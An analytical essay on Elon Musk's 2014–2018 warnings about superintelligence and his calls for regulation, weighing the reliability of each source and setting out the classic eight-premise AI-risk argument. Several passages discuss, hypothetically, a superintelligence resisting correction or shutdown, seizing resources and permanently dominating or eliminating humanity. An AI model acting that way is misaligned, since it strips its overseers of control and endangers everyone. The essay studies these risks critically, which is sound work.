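# Elon Musk's Arguments about AI Danger and His Calls for Regulation, 2014 to 2018

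## Background on Musk's statements and the AI-risk argument of 2014

Elon Musk, the chief executive of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, warned repeatedly between 2014 and 2018 that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity or permanently subjugate it. He also asked governments to regulate the technology before it did harm, which Preliasco (2018), in *Our Last Innovation?*, called a rare stance for a Silicon Valley titan. Philosophers and computer scientists had been making a similar case for years to a much smaller audience. It takes some work to establish how similar the arguments were, because theirs appeared in papers and books while Musk made his in interviews and short posts.

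Musk's warnings concerned superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. He usually called it "digital superintelligence" and distinguished it from narrow AI, which does one task, such as driving a car or playing Go. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual tasks a human can, lies between the two. Musk feared what philosophers call an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He expected narrow AI to put people out of work and to improve weapons, but he told an audience in 2018 that it was "not a species-level risk" (quoted in Syrmopoulos, *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’*).

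### How Musk knew the field

Musk, who was not an AI researcher, knew the field in 2014 mainly as an investor. He had invested early in Vicarious, a Californian start-up, and DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought that January. *Elon Musk* (Weiss, 2014) reports that he told CNBC he was not after a return and liked "to just keep an eye on what's going on". By October 2014 he had also sat for several months on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. At the end of 2015 he helped found the research laboratory OpenAI.

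He often cited this access in his arguments, speaking of "direct exposure" to DeepMind in 2014 and of being close to the cutting edge in 2018. His listeners could not check what he had seen, and an investor's view of a laboratory is better evidence of what its staff are doing now than of what they will achieve next. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a private exchange from February 2016 that offers a rare look at his technical judgement. Musk wrote that he was surprised the field was taking so long to "figure out concepts", which did not sound "super hard" to him. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, answered that concepts were one problem among several and that the field still lacked key ideas. Musk's reports from inside the laboratories deserve about the weight one would give those of any well-connected outsider.

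### The main statements, June 2014 to November 2018

None of the statements below is an essay or a paper. Most are answers to somebody's question.

| Date | Occasion and audience | Content in one line | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2014 | CNBC interview; television viewers | He invests in AI firms to watch them, and fears a "Terminator"-like outcome | Recording, apparently cut; transcript |
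| August 2014 | Twitter; the general public | He recommends Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and compares AI with nuclear weapons | Posts |
| Early October 2014 | Vanity Fair conference | AI has advanced further and faster than people realise | Press quotations from a stage interview |
| 24 October 2014 | MIT aeronautics symposium; students and engineers | AI is probably the biggest existential threat and may need regulatory oversight | Recording |
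| November 2014 | Edge.org, a site for essays by scientists | Something "seriously dangerous" could happen within five to ten years | Deleted comment |
| 22 February 2016 | Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI | A DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" | Private email |
| 27 April 2016 | Sam Teller, an aide, for a newspaper | The power of AI should be widely distributed | Private email |
| 15 July 2017 | National Governors Association, Providence | Governments should regulate AI before it does harm | Recording; unofficial transcript |
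| 27 February 2018 | Twitter, about the psychologist Steven Pinker | General AI differs in kind from narrow AI | Post |
| 11 March 2018 | South by Southwest (SXSW) festival, Austin | A public body should have insight into AI and then oversight of it | Recording; press quotations |
| 5 April 2018 | *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a documentary | Superintelligence could become an "immortal dictator" | Edited film |
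| 6–7 September 2018 | Joe Rogan's podcast | He has grown fatalistic after years of futile warnings | Recording; unofficial transcript |
| 31 October 2018 | Interview with Kara Swisher of Recode | A general business interview, with AI among its subjects | Recording |
| November 2018 | "Axios on HBO"; television viewers | People must merge with machines; regulation moves too slowly | Edited television programme |

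### How far to trust each kind of record

The best evidence of what Musk said at MIT is the video, which anyone can check. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* places the remarks at 1:07:20. He was answering an audience question, so his wording may be less careful than in a prepared text. News reports of the session are less reliable. International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* says MIT's president conducted the interview, while *Elon Musk Interviewed at MIT Centennial Celebration, October 2014* says the head of the aeronautics department did. That error doesn't affect the account of Musk's argument, but others do. At MIT he said "our biggest existential threat". Gènéthique, a bioethics news service, quotes him as guessing at "the greatest threat to our existence", apparently because his words were translated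 into French and back. A reader with only that version could not tell whether he had used the technical term "existential threat". The same caution applies to Gènéthique's quotation from the Vanity Fair conference.

Published recordings can also be incomplete. Consumerist's *Elon Musk Cites ‘Terminator’ As A Reason To “Keep An Eye On* (2014) quotes Musk's remarks in the CNBC interview from a Business Insider transcript, because CNBC's own clip seemed to leave them out.

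Unofficial transcripts are somewhat less reliable. The fullest text of the governors' meeting is e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, a volunteer transcript with obvious typing errors. It lacks the day's most famous line, that AI is "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", which Morris (2017) quoted in part in the headline *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*. Perhaps Musk said it in a part of the session that the transcriber skipped. Musk also claims "exposure" to cutting-edge AI in the transcript but "access" in Morris's report, which is a larger claim. These differences don't change what Musk wanted from the governors, but they are reasons not to base an argument on a single word.

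Coverage of the Rogan podcast shows the same problem more clearly. The Singju Post's long transcript is garbled in places (at one point Musk appears to say "Change out of the bottle", presumably about a genie), but it is still better than a summary. In the transcript, Musk says of people turning AI on each other, "I think most likely that will be the danger". In Fox Business' *Elon Musk takes a fatalistic view toward AI*, the quotation ends "That will be the danger", without his hedge. The date is also slightly uncertain. The Singju Post gives 7 September, while Chapman (2018), in *Elon Musk muses about life over whiskey and weed*, explains that the conversation began late on the Thursday and ran into the Friday.

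Several journalists quoted the same remarks by Musk at SXSW, but no two versions match exactly. Preliasco, writing for the festival's own magazine, quotes him as saying he is "really quite close to… the cutting edge", while Syrmopoulos has "very close". Syrmopoulos quotes him as calling the danger of AI "much bigger" than that of nuclear warheads, while SecurityBrief Asia's *Musk says AI 'more dangerous than nukes'*, which carries the longest quotation, has "much greater". The reports agree well on the substance of his remarks and can be trusted on that.

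Musk wrote his posts himself and they are dated, so their wording is not in doubt. *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker* (Morris, 2018) reproduces the full post of 27 February 2018. But a post leaves almost no room to explain the reasons for a claim, and its author may be joking or annoyed.

The Edge comment needs more care than anything else in the table. Musk's text appeared in November 2014 under "The Myth of AI", a discussion on Edge.org, and soon disappeared from the site. It survives because a reader posted a screenshot on Reddit. In *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, where readers discussed a copy, one guessed that a crank had written to Edge in Musk's name, and another pointed out how easily anyone could fake the image. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reported that Musk's spokespeople confirmed the words were his and explained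 that he had meant them as an email to Edge's founder, John Brockman, not for publication. His authorship is therefore fairly secure, but any single copy may be incomplete. TechRadar's *Elon Musk warns technology could kill us in five years* includes a sentence in which Musk calls himself "super pro technology", which is missing from the copy in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* carries a further copy. Because Musk thought he was writing privately, the text may be more candid than his speeches and is probably less careful.

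Chris Paine, who directed *Do You Trust This Computer?*, chose which of Musk's sentences to keep and what to put around them, so viewers cannot know what question Musk was answering or what qualification Paine cut. Press reports also differ in how they quote Musk's remark about a dictator from which we "could never escape" (Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* and Firstpost), "can never escape" (Ducharme (2018), *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*) or "would never escape" (Holley (2018), *Elon Musk issues stark warning about artificial intelligence*). UK Tech News' *Elon Musk warns AI could become an 'immortal dictator'* (2018) changes the meaning by paraphrasing him as saying that authoritarian governments build the system, whereas the quoted words refer to "one company or a small group of people". However, Musk paid for the film to be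 free on YouTube, which he is unlikely to have done if he thought Paine had misrepresented him.

The "Axios on HBO" interview is also an edited programme, and the written version at Axios' *Elon Musk* joins fragments of his speech with ellipses. Autoblog (2018) puts Swisher's interview at 80 minutes and focuses on cars, working hours and the press. Years later, Swisher reminded Musk that he had once compared humanity's future place to that of house cats and had since switched to anthills. The blogger apicciano reproduces this exchange in *Elon Musk Podcast*. Swisher's recollection is good evidence that Musk used both comparisons, but it doesn't reliably establish when.

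The emails became public mainly through litigation. Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024, alleging that they had broken a commitment to keep the laboratory a nonprofit. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an advisory jury found on 18 May 2026 that he had filed too late, and that the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. The jury did not rule on the merits, as Fortune noted, so the verdict does not settle whose reading of the emails is right.

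The emails are valuable evidence of what Musk thought, since he wrote most of them to colleagues and not for an audience. But the collection is lopsided, because the parties to a bitter dispute chose what to produce, OpenAI published some of the emails itself in March and December 2024, and several passages are redacted. Musk's email of 27 April 2016, about the power of AI and who should hold it, was also more or less a press statement, written in answer to a question that a New York Times researcher had sent to his office about Mark Zuckerberg's criticism of him.

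### The classic argument in eight premises

By the time Musk began to speak about AI, several people had already argued that it was an existential risk. Bostrom thought that the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, may have been the first to state the core of the argument, in 1965 (excerpt on Bookmate). Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

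The abstract of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not sounding an alarm. Later writers gave reasons to worry about his proviso. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that goal-seeking systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and guard their goals against change. In the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on AI for a book about global catastrophic risks, in which he warned against reading human motives into machines and argued that a self-improving system might abruptly surpass human intelligence. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, combined these arguments in *Superintelligence* (2014), and most of the names now used for them come from him.

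"The classic argument" here means the case as these writers had it in 2014. It comes down to eight premises.

1. Superintelligence is possible. Nothing known about physics or computing stops a machine from greatly exceeding the best human minds in nearly every field.
2. Takeoff may be fast. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it is fast, or "hard", if it takes days or months rather than decades.
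3. Intelligence and goals are independent. This is the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal.
4. Different goals call for the same means. This is instrumental convergence: most final goals give an agent reason to seek resources, to preserve itself and to keep its goals as they are.
5. Value specification is hard. Nobody knows how to give a system goals that fully capture what people want.
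6. Control may fail. The control problem is that of keeping a system more capable than its makers from acting against their interests, and they may not solve it in time.
7. The first system may gain a decisive strategic advantage. That is a lead in technology large enough to let its holder dominate the world.
8. The loss would be permanent. People who are extinct, or powerless under a system they cannot remove, get no second attempt.

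The argument starts from the possibility that someone builds a superintelligence, perhaps within months of the first human-level system. Intelligence alone does not give the system good goals, and its makers do not know how to give it good goals either, so it probably pursues something other than what people want. Whatever its goal, it has reason to take resources and resist correction. Its makers may be unable to stop it, it may be too far ahead for anyone else to stop it, and nobody can repair the result afterwards. Building superintelligence before solving value specification or control therefore poses a serious existential risk.

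The conclusion is about a risk, and several of the premises are qualified with "may". A sceptic could object that if each of the eight premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all eight are true would be about 17 per cent. I think most defenders would reply that this calculation is too harsh, because the premises are not independent and the argument does not need all of them.

 

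A slow takeoff would give people more time but would not make it easier to specify an AI's values. A group of AI systems could displace humanity without any one of them dominating the others. Even a 17 per cent chance of losing everything would be alarming.

The argument for AI risk depends on both orthogonality and instrumental convergence. In the Edge discussion that drew Musk's comment, Pinker observed that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and concluded that intelligent machines would have no reason to depose their masters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”*. The reply accepts Pinker's observation, which is the orthogonality thesis, but rejects his conclusion because of instrumental convergence. A machine whose only goal is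 to calculate digits of pi has no urge to dominate anyone, but more computing hardware would serve that goal, and so would removing people able to switch the machine off.

The eight premises do not include a date for the arrival of AGI, which a reader of Musk might expect to find. The physicist Lee Smolin took the argument to be a forecast from the growth of computing power, and MIRI replied that it was not. The group did not think AGI likely in the next decade or two, but wanted work to start early because the safety problem looked as if it would take several decades to solve. A forecast like the one in Musk's Edge comment is therefore an addition to the classic argument, which could still hold if the forecast proved wrong.

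MIRI asked for talent, since only a handful of people were then working on the safety of advanced AI, while Musk also wanted government to act. He asked for proactive regulation, meaning rules and oversight set up before a technology causes harm. He divided the government's task into insight, which means learning what developers are doing, and oversight, which means setting rules for them. Someone could accept all eight premises and still doubt that regulators would help, so the case for regulation needs separate support.

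### Matching Musk's words to the premises

Musk never went through the premises one by one, so a premise counts as stated here if he asserted it, or something stronger, in his own words in a surviving recording, transcript, post, email or direct quotation. For example, he told Rogan that "we will not control it", which is stronger than the premise that control may fail, so that premise counts as stated.

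A premise counts as implied if Musk did not assert it but one of his arguments fails without it. For example, he told the governors that regulation after the event comes "too late", which makes little sense unless the harm is permanent, so permanence is an implied premise. Bare agreement with another person's wording also counts only as implied. When Sutskever wrote to him in January 2016 about the danger of sharing research if a hard takeoff occurred, Musk's entire answer was "Yup", which shows that he did not object but not how much of the reasoning he accepted.

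A premise counts as contradicted if Musk said something that cannot be true if the premise is true. It counts as absent if he did not state, imply or contradict it. Where he said one thing in 2014 and the opposite in 2018, this report includes both statements with their dates.

The absence of a premise from Musk's statements is the weakest of these findings, because he may have believed a premise he did not mention. At MIT he had only a minute or two, in front of people who had come to hear about rockets, and nobody asked him about instrumental convergence. He had recommended Bostrom's book that August and had probably met all eight premises in it, though the recommendation does not show that he accepted them all. An absent premise shows only that the public did not hear it from him.

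## The scale of the danger, Superintelligence and "more dangerous than nukes"

In early August 2014, Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote, "We need to be super careful with AI", calling it "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a follow-up, he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but thought it "increasingly probable" that they were. Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* reproduces both posts with the date 3 August, while Scripps News's *Why Elon Musk Is Comparing Artificial Intelligence To Nukes* dates the first to Saturday, 2 August. The dates probably don't conflict, because a post sent late on Saturday evening in California would be dated Sunday further east.

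A boot loader is the small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and then has nothing left to do. If humanity is a boot loader, its role in history is to start up digital superintelligence and then play no further part. The metaphor would fit even if the machines killed no one, since people could still lose any say in what happens next, which would also be an existential risk.

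### What the recommendation committed Musk to

ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014) reports that Musk had already read *Superintelligence* before its American edition, which was due on 1 September. Calling a book "worth reading" implies that its question is serious and that the author handles it well enough to justify the time. It doesn't imply agreement with every premise, let alone with a particular probability.

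Some direct evidence suggests that Musk read such books selectively. He also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), as The Christian Science Monitor noted at the time, and several writers on the subject imagine a superintelligence using nanotechnology to take over. When asked about those scenarios for a 2017 Rolling Stone profile, Musk called them "complete rubbish" and said that physics ruled them out. The exchange appears in the unedited text of the profile, which its writer, Neil Strauss, posted on the blogging site Steemit because the magazine had cut parts of it for space. Musk thus rejected one of Bostrom's illustrations but did not undermine his argument, which requires only that a superintelligence would find some route to power.

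Bostrom opens the book with the history of AI and possible routes to superintelligence, including copying human brains into software. He then asks how fast takeoff would be and whether the leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the middle chapters he argues for orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and explains why catastrophe might be the default outcome. Much of the rest concerns remedies, such as confining a system, limiting what it can do or giving it suitable values, though one chapter deals with a world of many competing superintelligences. He ends by discussing the order in which people should want technologies to arrive.

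Bostrom is more tentative than the people who recommend him. He warns in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong, and he offers no figure of his own for the chance of catastrophe. He reports surveys of researchers whose median estimates put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. He told a conference that the threat came from what machine intelligence might become, not what it then was, a remark Business Insider quoted when it reported Musk's post. Musk's "potentially" is consistent with this caution, but his "increasingly probable" adds a claim about a trend to Bostrom's argument.

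### What "more dangerous" could mean

Musk did not explain his comparison of AI to nuclear weapons in 2014. He could have meant that AI's worst outcome is worse, that disaster is more likely, that people have weaker means of controlling it, or that the technology spreads more easily. AI does not exceed nuclear weapons by the same margin in all of these respects.

Musk's comparison is strongest when applied to the worst possible outcome. A full-scale nuclear war would be the largest disaster in history. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, most of them through famine as soot blocked the sunlight. But some people would survive, and nuclear weapons can't seek them out. A superintelligence that had reason to remove people could search for the last of them, and one that merely ruled over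 people could prevent them from ever recovering. This difference depends on the classic argument, so someone who thinks a superintelligence would be harmless, or easy to switch off, has no reason to accept it.

The comparison was weakest on likelihood, at least over the short run. Governments have used nuclear weapons twice in war and still hold around 12,000 warheads, while nobody had built a superintelligence by 2018. In any single year from 2014 to 2018, a nuclear disaster was surely more likely than one caused by superintelligence. Bruno Olshausen, a Berkeley professor who advised Vicarious, one of Musk's investments, told Business Insider that without an unforeseeable "major paradigm shift" he did not think people should worry yet about AI going out of control. Over a century, it is much less clear which disaster is more likely, and forecasters disagree widely.

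Governments own every nuclear weapon, inspectors look for the scarce materials that a bomb requires, and deterrence works to some extent because the people on the other side want to live. No comparable arrangements existed for AI when Musk was speaking. The larger difference is that a warhead has no goals, doesn't resist being dismantled, and doesn't get better at resisting. If the control problem is as hard as Bostrom thinks, a superintelligence would be harder to control than any weapon, even with a treaty and full inspections.

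Copying a trained AI system costs almost nothing, whereas every additional bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium. Training the most capable systems takes a lot of money and specialised hardware, so few organisations can build one from scratch, but a stolen or published copy removes that barrier. The spread of these systems matters most for misuse, because the fear that a system will escape its makers' control applies even if only one exists. Limiting the spread of AI would also deprive the public of much more than limiting the spread of warheads, because AI has many peaceful uses and warheads have hardly any.

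### A worked comparison of the two risks

One way to combine severity and likelihood is to multiply an event's probability by the loss it would cause. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human goals and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Humanity would lose its whole future in either case, so the losses are roughly equal and the risks can be compared by probability alone. On Ord's figures, AI is a hundred times more dangerous, which would more than justify "far more".

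Ord's numbers are one man's judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament on the same kinds of risk. Specialists on each danger debated for months with "superforecasters", generalists with a good record on shorter-term questions. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 and the chance of a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median answers and a rough calculation from them. The calculation assumes that the population is eight billion and that every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of it.

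| Who estimated, and for what | Chance of extinction | Chance of catastrophe, including extinction | Expected deaths, extinction only | Expected deaths, all catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI | 0.38% | 2.13% | 30 million | 44 million |
| Superforecasters, nuclear | 0.074% | 4% | 6 million | 37 million |
| Specialists, AI | 3% | 12% | 240 million | 312 million |
| Specialists, nuclear | 0.55% | 8% | 44 million | 104 million |

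In the superforecasters' row for AI, a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction, multiplied by eight billion people, gives about 30 million expected deaths. The remaining 1.75 percentage points are the chance of a catastrophe that leaves survivors, and 1.75 per cent of 800 million deaths adds another 14 million.

Both the specialists and the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at about five times the risk from nuclear weapons. When smaller catastrophes are included, the specialists' ratio drops to three and the superforecasters' to nearly one. On the superforecasters' figures, nuclear weapons would become the greater danger if the average catastrophe short of extinction killed more than about 14 per cent of humanity. Xia and colleagues estimate that a war between the largest nuclear powers would kill several times that share.

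These numbers deserve limited weight because subtracting one median from another is a crude method, the AI specialists and the nuclear specialists were different people, and the tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT. Still, the comparison shows that "more dangerous than nukes" is fairly easy to support if extinction is what counts. Defending "far more dangerous" requires either odds like Ord's or a reason for treating extinction as much worse than the death of most people alive.

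### From "potentially" to "far more"

Musk hedged his warnings less over time. He used "potentially" in August 2014 and "probably" in his MIT answer that October, but in the summer of 2017 he told the governors without qualification that AI was the greatest risk civilisation faced. In the unedited Rolling Stone text, he ranked climate change as the biggest threat of the century "except for AI". At SXSW on 11 March 2018, he called superintelligence the "single biggest existential crisis that we face", and the most pressing one, before adding, "Mark my words, AI is far more dangerous than nukes", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *7 Weird and Wild Things Elon Musk Said at SXSW*. Daily Kos' *Elon Musk at SWSX On Mars Rockets AI Energy* gives the phrase as "much more dangerous".

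In Austin, Musk offered the progress of game-playing programs as evidence. That progress bears on how soon powerful AI might arrive, but says little about how bad the outcome would be or whether people could prevent it. He may have thought that faster progress left less time to prepare and so made disaster more likely. That is a reasonable inference, but he didn't state it explicitly.

He was clearer about the purpose of the comparison. The fullest text of the session is Spaceship's *Elon Musk transcript* (2018), an edited version from an Australian investment firm. In it, Musk asks for a public body to confirm that developers are working safely, then talks about the danger of warheads and says that nobody would let just anyone build them, which "would be insane". So in 2018 he used the comparison chiefly to argue that society tightly controls nuclear weapons but hardly controls AI, which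 he considered the greater danger. That argument holds even with considerable doubt about the odds, because AI would need some supervision even if it were only roughly as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

### The 5 to 10 per cent chance of success

The only number Musk put on the danger in these years comes from a 2017 talk to employees of Neuralink, the company he founded to connect brains with computers. After showing them a documentary about AI, he said, "Maybe there's a five to 10 percent chance of success". The quoted remark doesn't define success. The Independent, quoting Rolling Stone's report, added "of making AI safe" in square brackets and took him to mean that humans had only a very small chance of being safe. The Next Web's *Elon Musk basically confirms AI is coming to eradicate the human race* (2017) went further and said that AI was probably going to kill everyone.

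On that reading, Musk put the chance of disaster at 90 to 95 per cent. But he was speaking to his own staff about their work, and he may have been giving the odds that his own projects would make the difference. If so, the remark implies no particular probability of doom, since somebody else might solve the problem or it might turn out milder than he feared.

Two other statements favour the milder reading. At SXSW Musk said he had given both SpaceX and Tesla a "less than 10%" chance of success when he started them. He seems to use figures in that range to mean that a venture is a long shot worth attempting, and both companies went on to succeed. In October 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 per cent, according to *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). If he believed in 2017 that there was a 90 per cent chance of disaster, he became far more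 optimistic over seven years in which AI advanced enormously. That is possible, but it is simpler to suppose that the 2017 figure was never a forecast about humanity.

The people around Bostrom mostly gave lower odds of doom than the press read into Musk's remark. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom polled participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimates were a 5 per cent chance that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 and a 1 per cent chance that nuclear war would. When Vincent Müller and Bostrom later surveyed AI researchers, respondents gave about a one in three chance that machine superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad", a wider category than extinction. Ord's 1 in 10 falls between the two. Musk's 2024 figure is within this range, while a 90 per cent chance of doom would have put him closer to Yudkowsky, who later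 wrote as though failure were almost certain.

All of these are opinions, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. The Oxford participants had also chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe. Still, their agreement that AI was a greater extinction risk than nuclear war shows that Musk's ranking was common within this small community before he voiced it.

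### Mars and the permanence of the loss

Musk's remarks about Mars show most clearly how he thought the two dangers differed. He has long justified SpaceX partly as insurance, arguing that a settlement on another planet could survive a disaster on Earth. The World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk wants to colonize Mars to prepare for World War III* (2018) reports him telling the SXSW audience that he wanted "enough of a seed of civilization somewhere else" to restore it after a nuclear war and perhaps shorten the dark ages. He was talking about a third world war, but in Spaceship's edited transcript the passage directly follows "far more dangerous than nukes", so a reader could easily conclude that he was offering Mars as protection against AI.

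He had already doubted that Mars would help against AI. The writer Walter Isaacson interviewed him on stage at the Vanity Fair conference in October 2014. When escape to Mars came up, Musk said that an AI apocalypse "may follow people from Earth", as quoted in Shortlist's *Real life Tony Stark fears AI could 'delete' humans*. Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, paraphrased him as saying that it likely would. Both versions are fair, because Musk's sentence contained both "more likely than not" and "may".

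Musk may have taken that answer from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Maureen Dowd reported in *Vanity Fair* in 2017 that Musk once told Hassabis that Mars would be a refuge if AI turned on humanity, and that Hassabis replied that AI would follow people there. Dowd placed the conversation only "a few years" earlier. If it took place before October 2014, Musk had accepted Hassabis's objection and was repeating it.

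Permanence is the last of the eight premises, and these remarks come close to stating it. Musk expected civilisation to recover from a nuclear war if a seed of it survived, but he thought a hostile superintelligence might pursue the seed. In 2014 he only implied the premise, since "may follow" leaves open whether anyone would escape. He had stated it outright by April 2018, when he spoke in Paine's documentary of a dictator from which people could never escape. He was sometimes less clear. In the Rolling Stone interview he said that living on several planets would protect civilisation against any single event, "man-made or natural", without making an exception for AI.

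### Whose loss Musk had in mind

Bostrom ranks extinction above every other disaster because of the number of people who would never live. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) he supposed that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, which allows for at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. On this view, a war that killed five billion people but left civilisation able to recover would be a far smaller loss than extinction, and the superforecasters' figures would make AI the greater danger by about five to one.

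Critics object that nobody is harmed by never existing, or that such large numbers would let a tiny and speculative probability override any present need. Musk's known statements on AI from these years contain nothing like Bostrom's calculation, so these objections don't apply directly to him. Asked what he was afraid of, he told Rolling Stone, "Extinction of human civilization", according to the unedited text of the interview. He also said in that interview that he had learned from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels that people should try to prolong civilisation and make any dark age less likely and shorter. At SXSW, according to Daily Kos, he spoke of expanding the scope and scale of human consciousness. These remarks suggest that he cares about the distant future because he wants civilisation to continue, not because of how many people might live in it.

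The difference is small for most practical purposes, because a 10 per cent chance that eight billion people die is reason enough to act, whatever one thinks about the unborn. It matters more for Musk's claim that AI is "far more dangerous than nukes". Unless he thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than nuclear war, he needed a reason to rank extinction well above a war that kills billions. His concern for the survival of civilisation is such a reason, though he did not quantify it.

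But valuing consciousness leaves a gap in Musk's argument. If what matters is that minds continue and grow, digital minds might do that better than human ones, and humanity would have done its job as a biological boot loader. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a future full of technical marvels with nobody conscious to enjoy them. He would count that as a catastrophe, but he allows that digital minds could live well. Musk's boot-loader post expressed dismay at humans being superseded, whatever their successors were like.

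Testifying on 28 April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk recalled a 2015 meeting with Google co-founder Larry Page. By Musk's account, Page predicted that AI would bring utopia. When Musk worried that Page was not taking the risks seriously, Page called him a "specieist", meaning somebody who favours humans over the digital life of the future. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, quotes Musk as telling the jury that this insult was the reason OpenAI existed. Musk also said that day that AI "could kill us all".

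Musk gave this account eleven years later, during a lawsuit, and it suited his case very well to say that he founded OpenAI to defend humanity against Google's indifference. The account also gives Page's side only through Musk. It has some outside support from Max Tegmark, a physicist whose Future of Life Institute had received money from Musk. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark described a debate between the two men in which Page made the same accusation. Tegmark was Musk's friend, but he published the book years before the lawsuit.

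The testimony is therefore decent evidence that the quarrel took place, but poor evidence of exactly what either man said about human extinction. It fits Musk's August 2014 post, in which he was already unwilling to see humans as a stage on the way to something else. Page's challenge deserved a fuller answer than Musk is known to have given. Musk could have replied that the machines might not be conscious, or that people now alive have a claim not to be replaced, however impressive their replacements.

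## The speed of progress and the timing of superintelligence

Musk thought that people had little time left to prepare for superintelligence. He often combined the claims that it is possible, that it is close, and that it will arrive suddenly, though each needs separate support. Someone could expect the first human-level system in 2090 and believe that it would surpass its makers within a week, while someone who expected it in 2025 could believe that progress from there to superintelligence would take a generation.

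The classic argument depends on superintelligence being possible. It still holds in a weaker form if takeoff is slow, and it doesn't require superintelligence to arrive soon. If the safety work takes forty years and AGI is thirty-five years away, people who wait until AGI looks close will start far too late.

### Possibility, and Musk's "100%"

Bostrom's case that superintelligence is possible starts from the human brain, which shows that matter can produce general intelligence. Evolution also built brains under limits that engineers don't face. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2014 ran about two billion cycles a second. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than about 120 metres per second, far below the speed of light, and a brain has to fit inside a skull. These facts don't explain how to write a superintelligent program, but they make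 it hard to believe that physics allows no better minds than the best human ones.

Musk assumed that digital superintelligence was possible, and by 2018 he was certain it was coming. Business Insider quotes him as saying in Paine's documentary that it "will happen in our lifetime, 100%". That prediction includes the first premise of his argument, that superintelligence is possible. But nobody has evidence that could support such certainty, which leaves no room for a war, a ban or an unexpected scientific obstacle.

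The same quotation includes "We have five years", which is harder to interpret. Musk was 46 when the film came out, so "our lifetime" could stretch into the 2060s, while five years would end in 2023. He may have meant five years to prepare. Paine may also have joined sentences that Musk spoke minutes apart.

### Whether Musk argued from recursive self-improvement

People who expect a fast takeoff usually cite recursive self-improvement, the cycle of machines designing better machines that drives Good's intelligence explosion. Bostrom proposes that the rate at which intelligence grows equals "optimization power", the skilled effort going into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of the next improvement.

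At first people supply nearly all the effort to improve the system. Past some point the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows with the system's intelligence. If the difficulty of improving the system stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty rises exponentially with intelligence, growth keeps slowing and is roughly logarithmic. The dispute about takeoff is largely about this difficulty, which nobody has measured for a system near human level.

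Musk argued publicly from recursive self-improvement, though never at length. At the Vanity Fair conference in October 2014, he told Isaacson that a superintelligent machine with a harmful goal would have "a very bad effect", particularly if it was engaged in recursive self-improvement (quoted in both Shortlist and Geier). He said self-improvement would make a bad situation worse but didn't explain how.

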